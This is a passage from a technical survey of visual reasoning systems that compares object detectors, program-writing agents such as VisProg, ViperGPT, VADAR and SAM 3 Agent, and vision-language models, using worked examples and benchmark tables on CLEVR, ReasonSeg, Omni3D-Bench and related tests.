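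*Mastering Negation* used a similar remedy. Its dataset gives each object true and false descriptions, both with and without negation, and training pushes the vectors for "red" and "not red" apart. Yang and colleagues report that average precision rose by up to 5.7 points on negated descriptions and up to 4.4 points on ordinary ones. The gain on ordinary descriptions suggests that the training also made the models more sensitive to adjectives.

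Negation remains a problem in systems built on SAM. *SSP-SAM* (2026), which adapts SAM to referring expressions, lists negation among the causes of misplaced masks, particularly when several objects are present. SAM 3 also accepts negative prompts for what to leave out. When *Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Meets SAM3* (2026) combined positive and negative prompts using only a few examples, SAM 3 often dropped correct masks as well.

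A program can avoid the word "without" by prompting the detector with "person" and then with "helmeted person", and removing the second set of results from the first. On the building site, correct results would be {A, B, C} and {A}, which leaves B and C. The subtraction itself adds no errors, but if the detector finds a helmeted person with the first prompt and misses them with the second, the program wrongly reports that person as bareheaded.

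## Programs and agents that reason over detector output

A program can supply an operation that a detector lacks, and a simple case is removing one set of boxes from another. Other systems supply all the operations a question needs. Early ones ran a fixed set of functions on a table of objects, while newer ones have a language model write the code, call the detector and sometimes check the results.

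### NS-VQA turns the image into a table

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, describe NS-VQA, a system for CLEVR's questions about rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders. It has three parts:

1. **Scene parser.** Mask R-CNN outlines each object and assigns it one of 48 classes, such as "blue rubber cube", which cover every combination of shape, material and colour. The system drops detections that score below 0.9. A second network takes each remaining segment together with the whole image and estimates properties such as the object's position in three dimensions.
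2. **Question parser.** A small language network translates the question into a program made of CLEVR's functions.
3. **Executor.** Ordinary Python code runs the program on the table of objects. It never receives the image.

Suppose the scene parser produces this table, where *x* increases to the right and *z* increases away from the camera:

| Object | Shape | Size | Colour | Material | *x* | *z* |
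|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cube | large | red | metal | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | sphere | small | blue | rubber | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | cylinder | large | blue | metal | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | cube | small | grey | rubber | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | sphere | large | grey | metal | −0.5 | 0.5 |

For the question "How many metal things are behind the small blue sphere?", the program runs as follows:

| Step | Result |
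|---|---|
| `scene` | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| `filter_size[small]` | 2, 4 |
| `filter_color[blue]` | 2 |
| `filter_shape[sphere]` | 2 |
| `unique` | object 2 |
| `relate_behind` | 1, 3, 4 (*z* greater than 1.5) |
| `filter_material[metal]` | 1, 3 |
| `count` | 2 |

Every step is a lookup or a comparison, so a wrong answer can be traced to a particular row or step. If the scene parser had labelled object 4 as metal, the answer would have been 3. If it had missed object 2, `unique` would have had nothing to return.

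NS-VQA answered 99.8 percent of CLEVR's questions correctly, compared with 92.6 percent for people. The scene parser learned from 4,000 images with every mask and attribute labelled. The question parser learned first from 270 example programs, three per question family, and then from other questions with only the correctness of the final answer as feedback. With one example program per family, accuracy was 74.4 percent.

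Mask R-CNN could not answer any of these questions without the parser and the executor, which supports the claim that detectors lack reasoning. But the result is also evidence that detector output can be used for reasoning. Once the table included attributes and coordinates, a few dozen short functions were enough to reason over it, and the table used less than 100 bytes per image.

CLEVR is a favourable case because the scene parser had learned every attribute that the questions mention. A separate executor also wasn't essential, since MAC, a network that learned from questions and answers with no example programs, scored 98.9 percent without one.

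Results on a variant of CLEVR show how much NS-VQA depends on its object table. In the training images, cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. The test images swapped the two sets of colours, and accuracy fell from 99.8 to 63.9 percent. The program executor still worked correctly, but the attribute network had learned to judge shape by colour and gave it the wrong shapes. When Yi and colleagues gave the system a shape recogniser that worked on greyscale images, accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 98.4 percent.

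NS-VQA did much worse on CLEVR-Humans, where its best score was 67.8 percent. CLEVR-Humans has the same images but questions that people wrote freely, so most of the drop probably came from translating the questions and from operations that the executor lacked. For example, the table contains the coordinates needed to find the object closest to the large cylinder, but CLEVR's functions have no operation for "closest". Adding one is easy, and Yi and colleagues did so for a version set in Minecraft, but it is hard to anticipate what people will ask.

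### VisProg and ViperGPT write programs for photographs

Neural module networks, an earlier approach, have small trained networks called modules for operations such as finding or comparing, and connect them in an order that depends on the question. The modules pass arrays of image features to one another, so they don't need a finished table of objects. Two later versions scored 83.7 and 96.9 percent on CLEVR, but both learned from about 700,000 example programs.

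Large language models removed the need to train a question parser. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which uses GPT-3 to write a program for each question. GPT-3 receives the question and a few examples of questions paired with programs, but never the image. The program can call 20 modules, including the text-prompted detector OWL-ViT, the question-answering model ViLT, and simple functions for cropping and counting.

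In one example, the question is whether a small truck is to the left or right of the people wearing helmets. The program sends the phrase "people wearing helmets" to the detector, crops the area to the left of the resulting boxes, and checks the crop for a small truck. It returns "left" if there is one and "right" otherwise. The program relies on the detector to work out who is wearing a helmet. If the detector returns every person in view, the remaining steps use the wrong boxes without any warning.

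VisProg scored 2.7 points higher than ViLT alone on GQA, a set of compositional questions about photographs. On NLVR, where the task is to judge whether a statement about a pair of images is true, it reached 62.4 percent accuracy without training on image pairs.

ViperGPT (2023) gives the language model a description of available Python functions and lets it write ordinary code. It also adds a depth model. A program in this style for the helmet question might be:

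```
people = find(image, "person")
wearing = [p for p in people if ask(p, "Is this person wearing a helmet?") == "yes"]
answer = len(wearing)
```

Here `ask` sends a crop of the photograph to a question-answering model. This call replaces `filter_wearing`, which a program limited to the object list could not run. The minimal pair with the helmet on a hook no longer rules out a correct answer, because the program can access the pixels again, but correctness depends on the question-answering model. Person C's crop contains a helmet that C is carrying, so a model that only detects whether a helmet is present will incorrectly return yes.

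### VADAR writes its own functions

VisProg and ViperGPT can call only the functions their designers provided. *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* (Marsili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes VADAR, a system in which language models write new functions. One model reads 15 sample questions without their answers and proposes functions that could be useful, such as `is_behind` or `find_closest_object_3D`. Another writes the code, and a Python interpreter runs it on placeholder inputs to catch errors. A third model then uses the finished functions to write a program for each question. The programs call models that locate objects, estimate depth and identify attributes such as colour.

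The project also introduced Omni3D-Bench, which has 500 questions about sizes and distances in photographs. A typical question gives the height of a chair as 6 metres and asks for the height of a table. An object's real height is proportional to its height in pixels multiplied by its distance from the camera. If the chair is 200 pixels high and 3 metres away, and the table is 100 pixels high and 4.5 metres away, the answer is

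6 × (100 × 4.5) / (200 × 3) = 4.5 metres

If the depth model places the table 10 percent too far away, the same correct program returns 4.95.

Marsili and colleagues also tested the programs with perfect vision tools. On CLEVR, they replaced each tool's output with the true value from the scene description. For 50 of the Omni3D-Bench questions, they checked by hand whether each program was correct.

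| System | CLEVR | CLEVR, perfect vision | Omni3D-Bench | 50 Omni3D-Bench questions, perfect vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg | 31.2% | 39.9% | 13.5% | 66.0% |
| ViperGPT | 26.2% | 42.6% | 26.7% | 54.9% |
| VADAR | 53.6% | 83.0% | 40.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o without tools | 58.4% | – | 42.9% | – |

With its real vision tools, VADAR got about 46 percent of the CLEVR questions wrong. Perfect tools reduced that to 17 percent, so most of its errors came from vision and the rest from programs. Perfect vision helped VisProg and ViperGPT much less on CLEVR, which means most of their programs were wrong. These programs often ignored part of the question or passed the whole question to a question-answering model. Both systems also confused "behind" with "above". For example, VisProg's function for cropping the area behind an object crops the area above it in the picture.

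On easier questions, by contrast, *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports that most errors came from the vision models and very few programs were wrong. This finding comes from a manual check of 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets, including GQA. GQA questions usually need only one or two steps, while CLEVR questions can chain together several relations. VADAR also struggled with questions that needed five or more steps.

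Marsili and colleagues argue that better vision tools may be a more practical route to spatial reasoning than training larger general models. The perfect-vision scores partly support this, but they are upper limits. VADAR's 83.0 percent isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 58.4 because only VADAR was given perfect vision. With real tools, VADAR scored slightly below GPT-4o on both benchmarks, and on a sample of GQA it scored 46.1 percent to GPT-4o's 54.9. VADAR's GQA score doesn't come entirely from composing detections, because it sent a question about the whole image to a question-answering model in 24 percent of cases, as VisProg did in 34 percent.

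### Checking results before continuing

VisProg, ViperGPT and VADAR write the entire program before they have any information from the image. If a mask covers the wrong object, the program uses it anyway.

Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialClaw*, tested whether working in steps helps. Their system writes a short piece of Python, runs it, and receives the printed results and any masks or plots it chose to display. It then writes the next piece, for up to 30 steps. The tools include SAM 3 and a model that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions. The comparison used the same vision-language model, Gemma 4 31B, and the same tools throughout:

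| Way of using the tools | Omni3D-Bench | Average of 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 51.7% | 53.4% |
| One complete program | 48.2% | 55.2% |
| Separate calls in a fixed format | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| Code written step by step | 54.3% | 59.9% |

On Omni3D-Bench, writing one complete program gave worse results than using no tools. VADAR scored 44.6 percent with Gemma 4 31B. *pySpatial* (2026), which builds a three-dimensional reconstruction before it answers, reports beating VADAR by 3.8 points on this benchmark. When Cho and colleagues ran pySpatial with Gemma, it beat VADAR by 6 points but still fell just short of the model without tools. A program can therefore discard information that the language model would have used if it had answered directly from the photograph.

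Detection and reconstruction still contribute. In a test on 15 benchmarks, a smaller Gemma model averaged 56.9 percent with the full system, 51.4 when it could write code but not use SAM 3 or the reconstruction model, and 48.7 with no tools. The benefit was smaller for the largest model tested, Qwen3.5-397B, whose average rose by 3.1 points. On Omni3D-Bench, that model did slightly worse with tools than without them.

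Newer systems keep the same basic structure. The counting tool in *S-Agent* (2026) detects candidate objects, filters them by an attribute or relation, and counts those that remain, as a program would to answer the helmet question. *S-Agent 2.0* (2026) gives similar tools to a general coding agent, along with a stored description of the scene that the agent can consult and update.

### SAM 3 Agent proposes a phrase and checks the masks

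SAM 3 accepts only short noun phrases, so its designers built an agent for harder requests. Carion and colleagues describe a loop between SAM 3 and a vision-language model:

1. The language model reads the request, examines the image and proposes a simple phrase.
2. SAM 3 returns every mask that matches the phrase, and the system draws the masks on the image with numbers.
3. The language model selects masks by number, examines them one at a time, tries another phrase, or reports that nothing in the image fits.

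For "the person on the ladder", the agent could prompt SAM 3 with "person", receive masks for A, B and C, and select B's. SAM 3 has to find the people, and the language model has to judge from the picture who is on the ladder.

In one published example, a language model using SAM 3 was asked to find "the stronger Mario" on a banner with pixel-art figures. SAM 3 returned nothing for "stronger Mario" or "Mario", but it returned four masks for "pixel character", and the language model chose the right one. In another example, the language model was asked to find a black object that protects from rain, held by a person in jeans. It correctly proposed "black umbrella" but then selected the wrong umbrella. SAM 3 had already found the candidates, so the failure was in judging the relation between an umbrella and a person.

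Hard requests can take up to 60 steps. To keep the history manageable, the system deletes the old masks whenever the agent tries a new phrase and keeps only a list of the phrases used. The final answer can include masks only from the latest phrase, so an agent asked to mark both the ladder and the helmets would need one phrase that covers them all.

### The effect of changing the language model

ReasonSeg, a benchmark for reasoning segmentation, contains requests that describe an object indirectly. For example, one request about a picture of tea-making is for the container that someone would probably use next to pour hot water. The validation set has 200 requests and the test set has 779.

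The main score, gIoU, is the average IoU over all requests. Another measure, cIoU, divides the total intersection of the predicted and correct masks across the dataset by their total union, so large objects dominate it. Suppose a model outlines a large object with an IoU of 0.9 and a union of 50,000 pixels, and a small one with an IoU of 0.1 and a union of 500 pixels. Its gIoU is 50%, but its cIoU is 89%.

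Carion and colleagues kept SAM 3 and the agent's instructions the same and changed only the language model:

| Language model in SAM 3 Agent | Validation gIoU | Test gIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking | 76.6 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0 | 74.0 |

The validation score was 14.8 points higher with the strongest language model than with the weakest, though both used the same segmenter, SAM 3. SAM 3 could evidently produce good masks for many of the objects the weaker agent got wrong. The difference came from the phrases the language model proposed, the masks it selected and its decisions about when to stop.

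The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning over SAM 3's output because the language model also receives the image. Gemini may be better at inferring that tea requires a kettle, but it may also be better at recognising the kettle or identifying which person is holding the umbrella. Researchers could separate these abilities by giving each language model only the labels and coordinates of the masks. The gap between models might then be much smaller.

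*LLMSeg* (Hamdi, 2026) gave SAM 3 the full requests without an agent, and SAM 3 scored only 13.1 on validation. When Hamdi ran the agent with three newer language models, the scores were all between 72.4 and 73.1. The similar scores may mean that SAM 3's masks or the benchmark's labels now limit performance, although Hamdi's version of the agent could also differ from the original.

### LISA and other models trained for reasoning segmentation

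LISA trains a language model and a segmenter to work together without a loop. The language model takes the request and the image as input and outputs a special token for the requested object. A decoder from SAM then turns the token's internal vector into a mask. *RSAgent* (2025) classes LISA with models that predict a mask in one pass, without writing out their reasoning. The later system Seg-Zero trains a language model to reason in text before it prompts SAM.

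| System | Trained on ReasonSeg? | Validation gIoU | Test gIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA 13B | No | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| LISA 13B | Yes | 65.0 | 61.3 |
| Seg-Zero 7B | No | 62.6 | 57.5 |
| SAM 3 Agent, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | No | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| SAM 3 Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 77.0 | 74.0 |

With a small language model, the agent is roughly level with the trained systems on validation and somewhat ahead on the test set. With Gemini, it is well ahead of them without training on the task. But Gemini is a much stronger model than the one inside LISA, so the table doesn't show that an agent loop is better than end-to-end training. LISA also has a higher cIoU than the Gemini agent on validation, 72.9 to 66.0, but a lower one on the test set, 62.2 to 72.1.

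Some systems from 2026 need no training for segmentation. *Seg-Agent* (2026) combines a language model with SAM 2, and its 7B version scores 61.7 on validation, close to trained systems of that size. LLMSeg replaces the segmenter with a general vision-language model, which places points around the object, and ordinary code, which draws a curve through or near them. The model can then check and correct the result.

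With GPT-6 Astra, LLMSeg scored 74.2 on validation before any corrections, slightly above Hamdi's runs of SAM 3 Agent. Using the same language model in both systems is a fairer test of what SAM 3 adds. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, SAM 3 Agent scored higher on gIoU (72.4 to 69.6), but LLMSeg scored higher on cIoU (71.5 to 62.0). So a competitive score on ReasonSeg no longer requires a dedicated segmenter. SAM 3 is still much faster, processing an image in about 30 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, while LLMSeg with Gemini took an average of 159 seconds. SAM 3 also outlines ordinary objects more precisely, with an average precision of 59.2 on a sample of COCO, compared with 50.5 for LLMSeg.

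### Missed objects, missing predicates and wrong programs

A program sometimes misses objects because of a tool's settings, not its model. The agent in *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026) discards masks that score below 0.25 and returns at most 20 masks per call. If a photograph shows 30 workers, a program that counts the masks from one call returns at most 20, even if the model, SAM 3.1, found all 30. The agent can crop the image and count in parts, but only if something prompts it to. SAM 3 Agent has a similar weakness because it can choose among SAM 3's masks but can't draw a missing one.

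Programs and agents also fail when no tool can check the predicate in the question, such as whether person B's weight rests on the ladder. VADAR can send such a question to GPT-4o with the person's box drawn on the image, and SpatialClaw can send it to a separate vision-language model. The code still organises the steps, but the answer depends on the vision-language model's output.

Wrong programs are harder to notice than missing tools because they often run normally. VADAR's interpreter catches code that crashes, but a function that confuses left with right passes that test and returns an answer. When Marsili and colleagues had a language model write programs without first building a library of functions, it often compared depths to decide which object was further left. On a sample of 100 CLEVR questions, that version scored 60.7 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for the full system.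 Users can find such errors if they read the code, whereas a network that returns only an answer gives them no code to check.

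## Vision-language models that answer questions directly

A vision-language model (VLM) computes *g*(image, question) = answer in a single network, without an intermediate object list, and writes the answer as text. Because the VLM receives the photograph itself, it can in principle tell the helmet on a wall hook from a worn one, but it still has to learn to do so.

### From patches to an answer

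Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma (2026), in *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?*, tested six VLMs that share one basic design. Suppose a model of this kind receives the building-site photograph and the question "How many people are wearing helmets?" With typical sizes, it works as follows:

1. **Vision encoder.** The encoder cuts the 640-by-480 photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 40 × 30 = 1,200 patches, and turns each into a vector. The patches exchange information, so the vector for a piece of helmet can reflect the head below it.
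2. **Merger.** To save computation, a small network combines each block of four neighbouring vectors into one. This leaves 300 visual tokens in the same format that the language model uses for words.
3. **Language model.** The visual tokens and the words of the question form a single sequence. The network calculates a probability for every possible next token, outputs one, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

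Within the language model, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token a weight and mixes the tokens' contents in proportion to those weights. When the model is about to write a number, it can give more weight to the tokens that cover helmets and heads. The design has no built-in equivalent of `filter_wearing` or `count`, so the model has to learn such operations in training.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, for example by going through the workers one at a time. Each step becomes part of the sequence, so the model can use it when generating later tokens.

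Some systems can also crop and enlarge part of the photograph. Helmet 2 covers 45 by 40 pixels, less than the area of two visual tokens. If the system enlarges a crop around it by a factor of four in each dimension, the helmet covers the area of about 28 tokens. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) argues that this ability to choose where to look is a major part of what current VLMs lack.

### Early scores on CLEVR

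The first question-answering networks also received the image and the question, and they did badly on CLEVR's questions. *Learning Visual Question Answering by Bootstrapping Hard Attention* (2018) lists their scores:

| System | All questions | Counting | Comparing attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 46.8% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| Image and question, simply joined | 52.3% | 43.7% | 53.0% |
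| With attention over the image | 68.5% | 52.2% | 52.3% |
| Relation network (2017) | 95.5% | 90.1% | 97.1% |
| People | 92.6% | 86.7% | 96.0% |

Adding the image to the question raised the overall score by only 5.5 points. Attention helped a network find one object and report its colour or shape, but the network was still close to guessing when asked whether two objects had the same colour or size. Johnson and colleagues suggest that it couldn't attend to two objects at once. It answered 92 percent of attribute questions correctly when they followed a single chain of relations, but 74 percent when they joined two separate conditions with "and".

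The relation network had the same two inputs but added a step that compares every pair of image regions in light of the question, much as the later counting network RCN does. *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (2017), which introduced the relation network, concluded that the main difficulty in CLEVR is its relations, not the language or the vision.

### Humanity's First Exam

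For the leading models of late 2026, the difficulty has largely moved to vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It has the same structure as the helmet question. Text-only questions make up 42 percent of the exam.

The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that four tries at each of the four variants, 16 tries in all, are all correct. Suppose a model always gets three variants right and gets the fourth right five times out of six. Its accuracy on a single try is 23/24, or 96 percent. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six tries at the fourth variant avoid the mistake, so the family scores 33 percent.

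| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, maths and symbols | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

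The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on one try, but averaged 86 percent on the strict score. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it got right on only some tries.

People also get some of these questions wrong. Individuals working with pen and paper correctly answered 90.8 percent of the original questions, one from each family. Nobody measured how consistent people are across 16 tries.

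Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several slightly older models had failed, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a VLM fails on everyday questions. The tested models had no tools, so the scores also don't reflect any benefit from calling a detector or running code.

### Seeing and combining

An AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, attributed 73 percent of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72 percent. Both judges were also among the models being tested, and human annotators only spot-checked the labels.

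The effect of extra reasoning supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on a judge. With more reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on maths and symbols, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision. If the model's main problem on the vision questions were combining facts correctly, more written steps should have helped more.

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-6 Astra with published human scores:

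| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning about images | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Logical puzzles in pictures | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Telling fine details apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |

The model's largest deficit is in recognition, but its logic score shows it also has some trouble combining what it recognises. Tests of causal reasoning have also exposed weaknesses, mostly in older models.

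The 73 percent figure makes the line between seeing and combining look clearer than it is. The two largest groups of errors were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 percent of wrong answers) and miscounts (23 percent). A model that reports five mugs instead of six may have overlooked one (a failure of vision) or lost track of which ones it had counted (a failure of the counting procedure). A judge can't always determine from the answer which happened. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses of this kind.

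Models can score much lower on benchmarks that focus on perception. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about pictures, each of which three people independently answered correctly. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6 percent of them even with three tries at each question, and only 27.5 percent of the counting questions. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, which lowers every score and may partly explain why models count so much better on CountBench.

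Vision-language models have difficulty with individual perceptual skills even when a question requires little combining of them. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reproduces September 2026 scores from PerceptionBench, which tests these skills separately. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7 percent on visual relations, 62.4 percent on counting and 55.5 percent on depth.

### The binding problem

One explanation for these errors is a failure of binding, a concept from research on human vision. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding as the ability to tell which features belong to which objects. If person A wears a yellow helmet and person C carries a white one, a model that makes a binding error might report that A's helmet is white, even though it has detected both colours and both people.

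A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a network represented a scene by adding up the vectors for all the features in it. A red L and a green T would then have the same total as a green L and a red T:

(red + L) + (green + T) = (green + L) + (red + T)

The two scenes would be a minimal pair for this network. Real VLMs keep separate tokens for different places in the image, so they lose less of the information, but the features of different objects can still interfere with each other.

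In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), Campbell, Rane and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an easy search task, the models had to say whether a green circle was present among red circles. They were always right, even with 50 other objects. In a harder version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so every other object shared either its color or its shape. Accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. People show a similar pattern when they have to answer too quickly to check the objects one by one.

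The same models counted up to about five objects well but did much worse from six onwards. They counted better when the objects all had different colours and shapes than when they were identical, so the number of objects alone can't explain the errors. Interference between similar objects would account for the difference. The models also made more mistakes describing whole scenes when more of the objects shared features.

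Newer models largely solve the search task. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested models on searching for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 items, GPT-4o and o4-mini scored 50 and 54 percent, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 98 percent. There were only 25 trials for each combination of conditions, so small differences mean little. GPT-5.5 wrote more reasoning tokens as the display grew, as if it were checking items in turn. Claude Opus 4.8 was just as accurate but wrote about five tokens whatever the display size, so the task doesn't require long written reasoning.

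*Formalizing the Binding Problem* describes VLMs as much worse at binding than the brain, but the studies it cites for this date from 2025 or earlier. The perception errors in Humanity's First Exam show that the latest models still confuse things in pictures, though not how many of those errors come from binding.

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026), Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues looked for interference inside a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They found that it represents objects largely through shared features, so its representation of a green T is similar to those of both a green L and a red T. During a search, the model's attention went mainly to objects that shared a feature with the target. The advantage of shared features is that a model that has learned "green" and "T" separately can recognise a green T it has never encountered.

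Pointing to objects one at a time appears to reduce the interference. Molmo-7B, which learned to write each object's coordinates before giving a total, attends to one object after another as it writes. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced its attention pattern for one object with the pattern for an object later in the sequence, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between, which showed that the attention was driving the count. They also report that training other small open models to point eliminated those models' binding errors. The written coordinates serve as a short object list that the VLM makes in response to the question.

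### Where visual tokens merge

Another possible weak point is the merger between the vision encoder and the language model. Maheshwari and colleagues first tested six VLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, on computer-generated indoor scenes. The models scored 53 to 97 percent on questions about how to rearrange visible objects into a given order. They scored only 6 to 45 percent on questions about what lies behind an object, such as what removing it would reveal, and no more than 7 percent on naming every object reflected in a surface. The rearrangement questions are close to what a program could answer from an object list, while the others depend on the scene's three-dimensional layout.

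To find where the failure arises, Maheshwari and colleagues examined 163 wrong answers about hidden objects from one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They replaced the patches covering a relevant object with noise, which made the model's original answer less likely. Then they restored the undamaged values at one stage of the network and measured how much of the drop this reversed:

recovery = (*p* restored − *p* damaged) / (*p* original − *p* damaged)

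If the answer's probability starts at 0.60, falls to 0.20 after the damage and rises to 0.28 after one stage is restored, recovery is 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2. In the experiment, recovery was close to 1 throughout the vision encoder, fell to between 0.15 and 0.30 in the merger, and returned to 1 at the first layer of the language model. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that spatial information becomes inaccessible when the model compresses its visual tokens.

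That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond what the experiment shows. All 163 original answers were wrong, so "recovery" means returning to the same wrong answer. This helps trace what produced the mistake, but it doesn't directly show where the information needed for the right answer was lost. The model also has four mergers, so restoring one may have little effect while the others still pass on damaged values.

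Maheshwari and colleagues present the merger result as a finding about one model. The other five models have the same general structure, but nobody has shown that they lose information at the same point. Newer models may also be better at the underlying task. On other tests of three-dimensional and multi-view reasoning, Rasheed and colleagues report 89.6 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 66.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 94.1 for people. But partly hidden objects remain a problem, and appeared in 16 percent of the failures Kelly and colleagues examined.

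### Do VLMs make detectors obsolete?

BLINK, a 2024 benchmark by Xingyu Fu and colleagues, turned classic computer-vision tasks, such as judging which of two points is closer, into multiple-choice questions. People scored 95.7 percent and GPT-4V scored 51.3 percent. Specialist vision models also did much better than the vision-language models.

The gap on BLINK has narrowed since then. Wizwand's *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 87.4 for Gemini 3 Pro in January 2026 and 66.5 for GPT-5. Wizwand's *General Multimodal Understanding on BLINK* lists 57.9 for GPT-5, so differences of several points between published scores may come from the test setup.

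VLMs can now also produce the detector's own kind of output. Rasheed and colleagues compared six general models with specialist systems:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Other five VLMs | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (F1) | 89.1 | 31.1–87.0 | 78.4 |
| Segmentation (average IoU) | 81.3 | 41.3–70.9 | 77.0 |
| Body pose (average precision) | 75.2 | 19.6–52.5 | 83.6 |
| Depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.82–1.29 | 0.44 |
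| Video segmentation | 84.5 | 32.0–57.9 | 91.0 |

The detection result is strong evidence that a general model can locate objects well, but the comparison didn't include YOLO or Mask R-CNN. The specialist detector was Rex-Omni, a language model that writes coordinates, and the specialist segmenter was SAM 3 Agent, which also contains a VLM. A box needed an IoU of only 0.5 to count as correct, so the test doesn't show which model draws tighter boxes. Only Qwen 3.8 Max came close to GPT-6 Astra in detection. In very crowded scenes on PBench, an older and smaller Qwen model did far worse than SAM 3.

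Specialist models still estimate depth and pose better than VLMs, and spatial questions often need these measurements. A VLM may correctly answer that C is closer than A but be unable to estimate the difference in metres.

Detectors have a much wider advantage in speed and cost. Roboflow's *GPT-6 Astra vs Grok 4.6* reports that GPT-6 Astra takes an average of 9.9 seconds and costs $0.034 per image task, while SAM 3 needs about 0.03 seconds. A building-site camera that sends one frame per second for ten hours produces 36,000 frames. Analysing them with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1,200 a day at that price, and about ten requests would have to run at once to keep up. GPT-6 Astra's detection accuracy also varies with the test. It scored 82.1 percent in the same comparison but 65.0 percent on a newer set of images, where it ranked fourth among 51 models (Roboflow, 2026).

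A leading VLM has probably made a separate detector unnecessary for someone with a single photograph and an unusual question. There is a stronger case for combining a VLM with specialist models when the task involves continuous video or precise measurement. Rasheed and colleagues suggest leaving interpretation and planning to the general model and calling specialist models for exact geometry, a division that tool-using agents already follow. They found that tools improved counting and text reading at 1.04 to 1.20 times the original cost, while more reasoning could cost up to 13 times as much for a small gain.

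A site operator could run a detector on every frame and send a VLM only those in which someone appears to be near a ladder. This would greatly reduce the cost, but if the detector missed a worker, the VLM would never receive the frame and could not correct the error.
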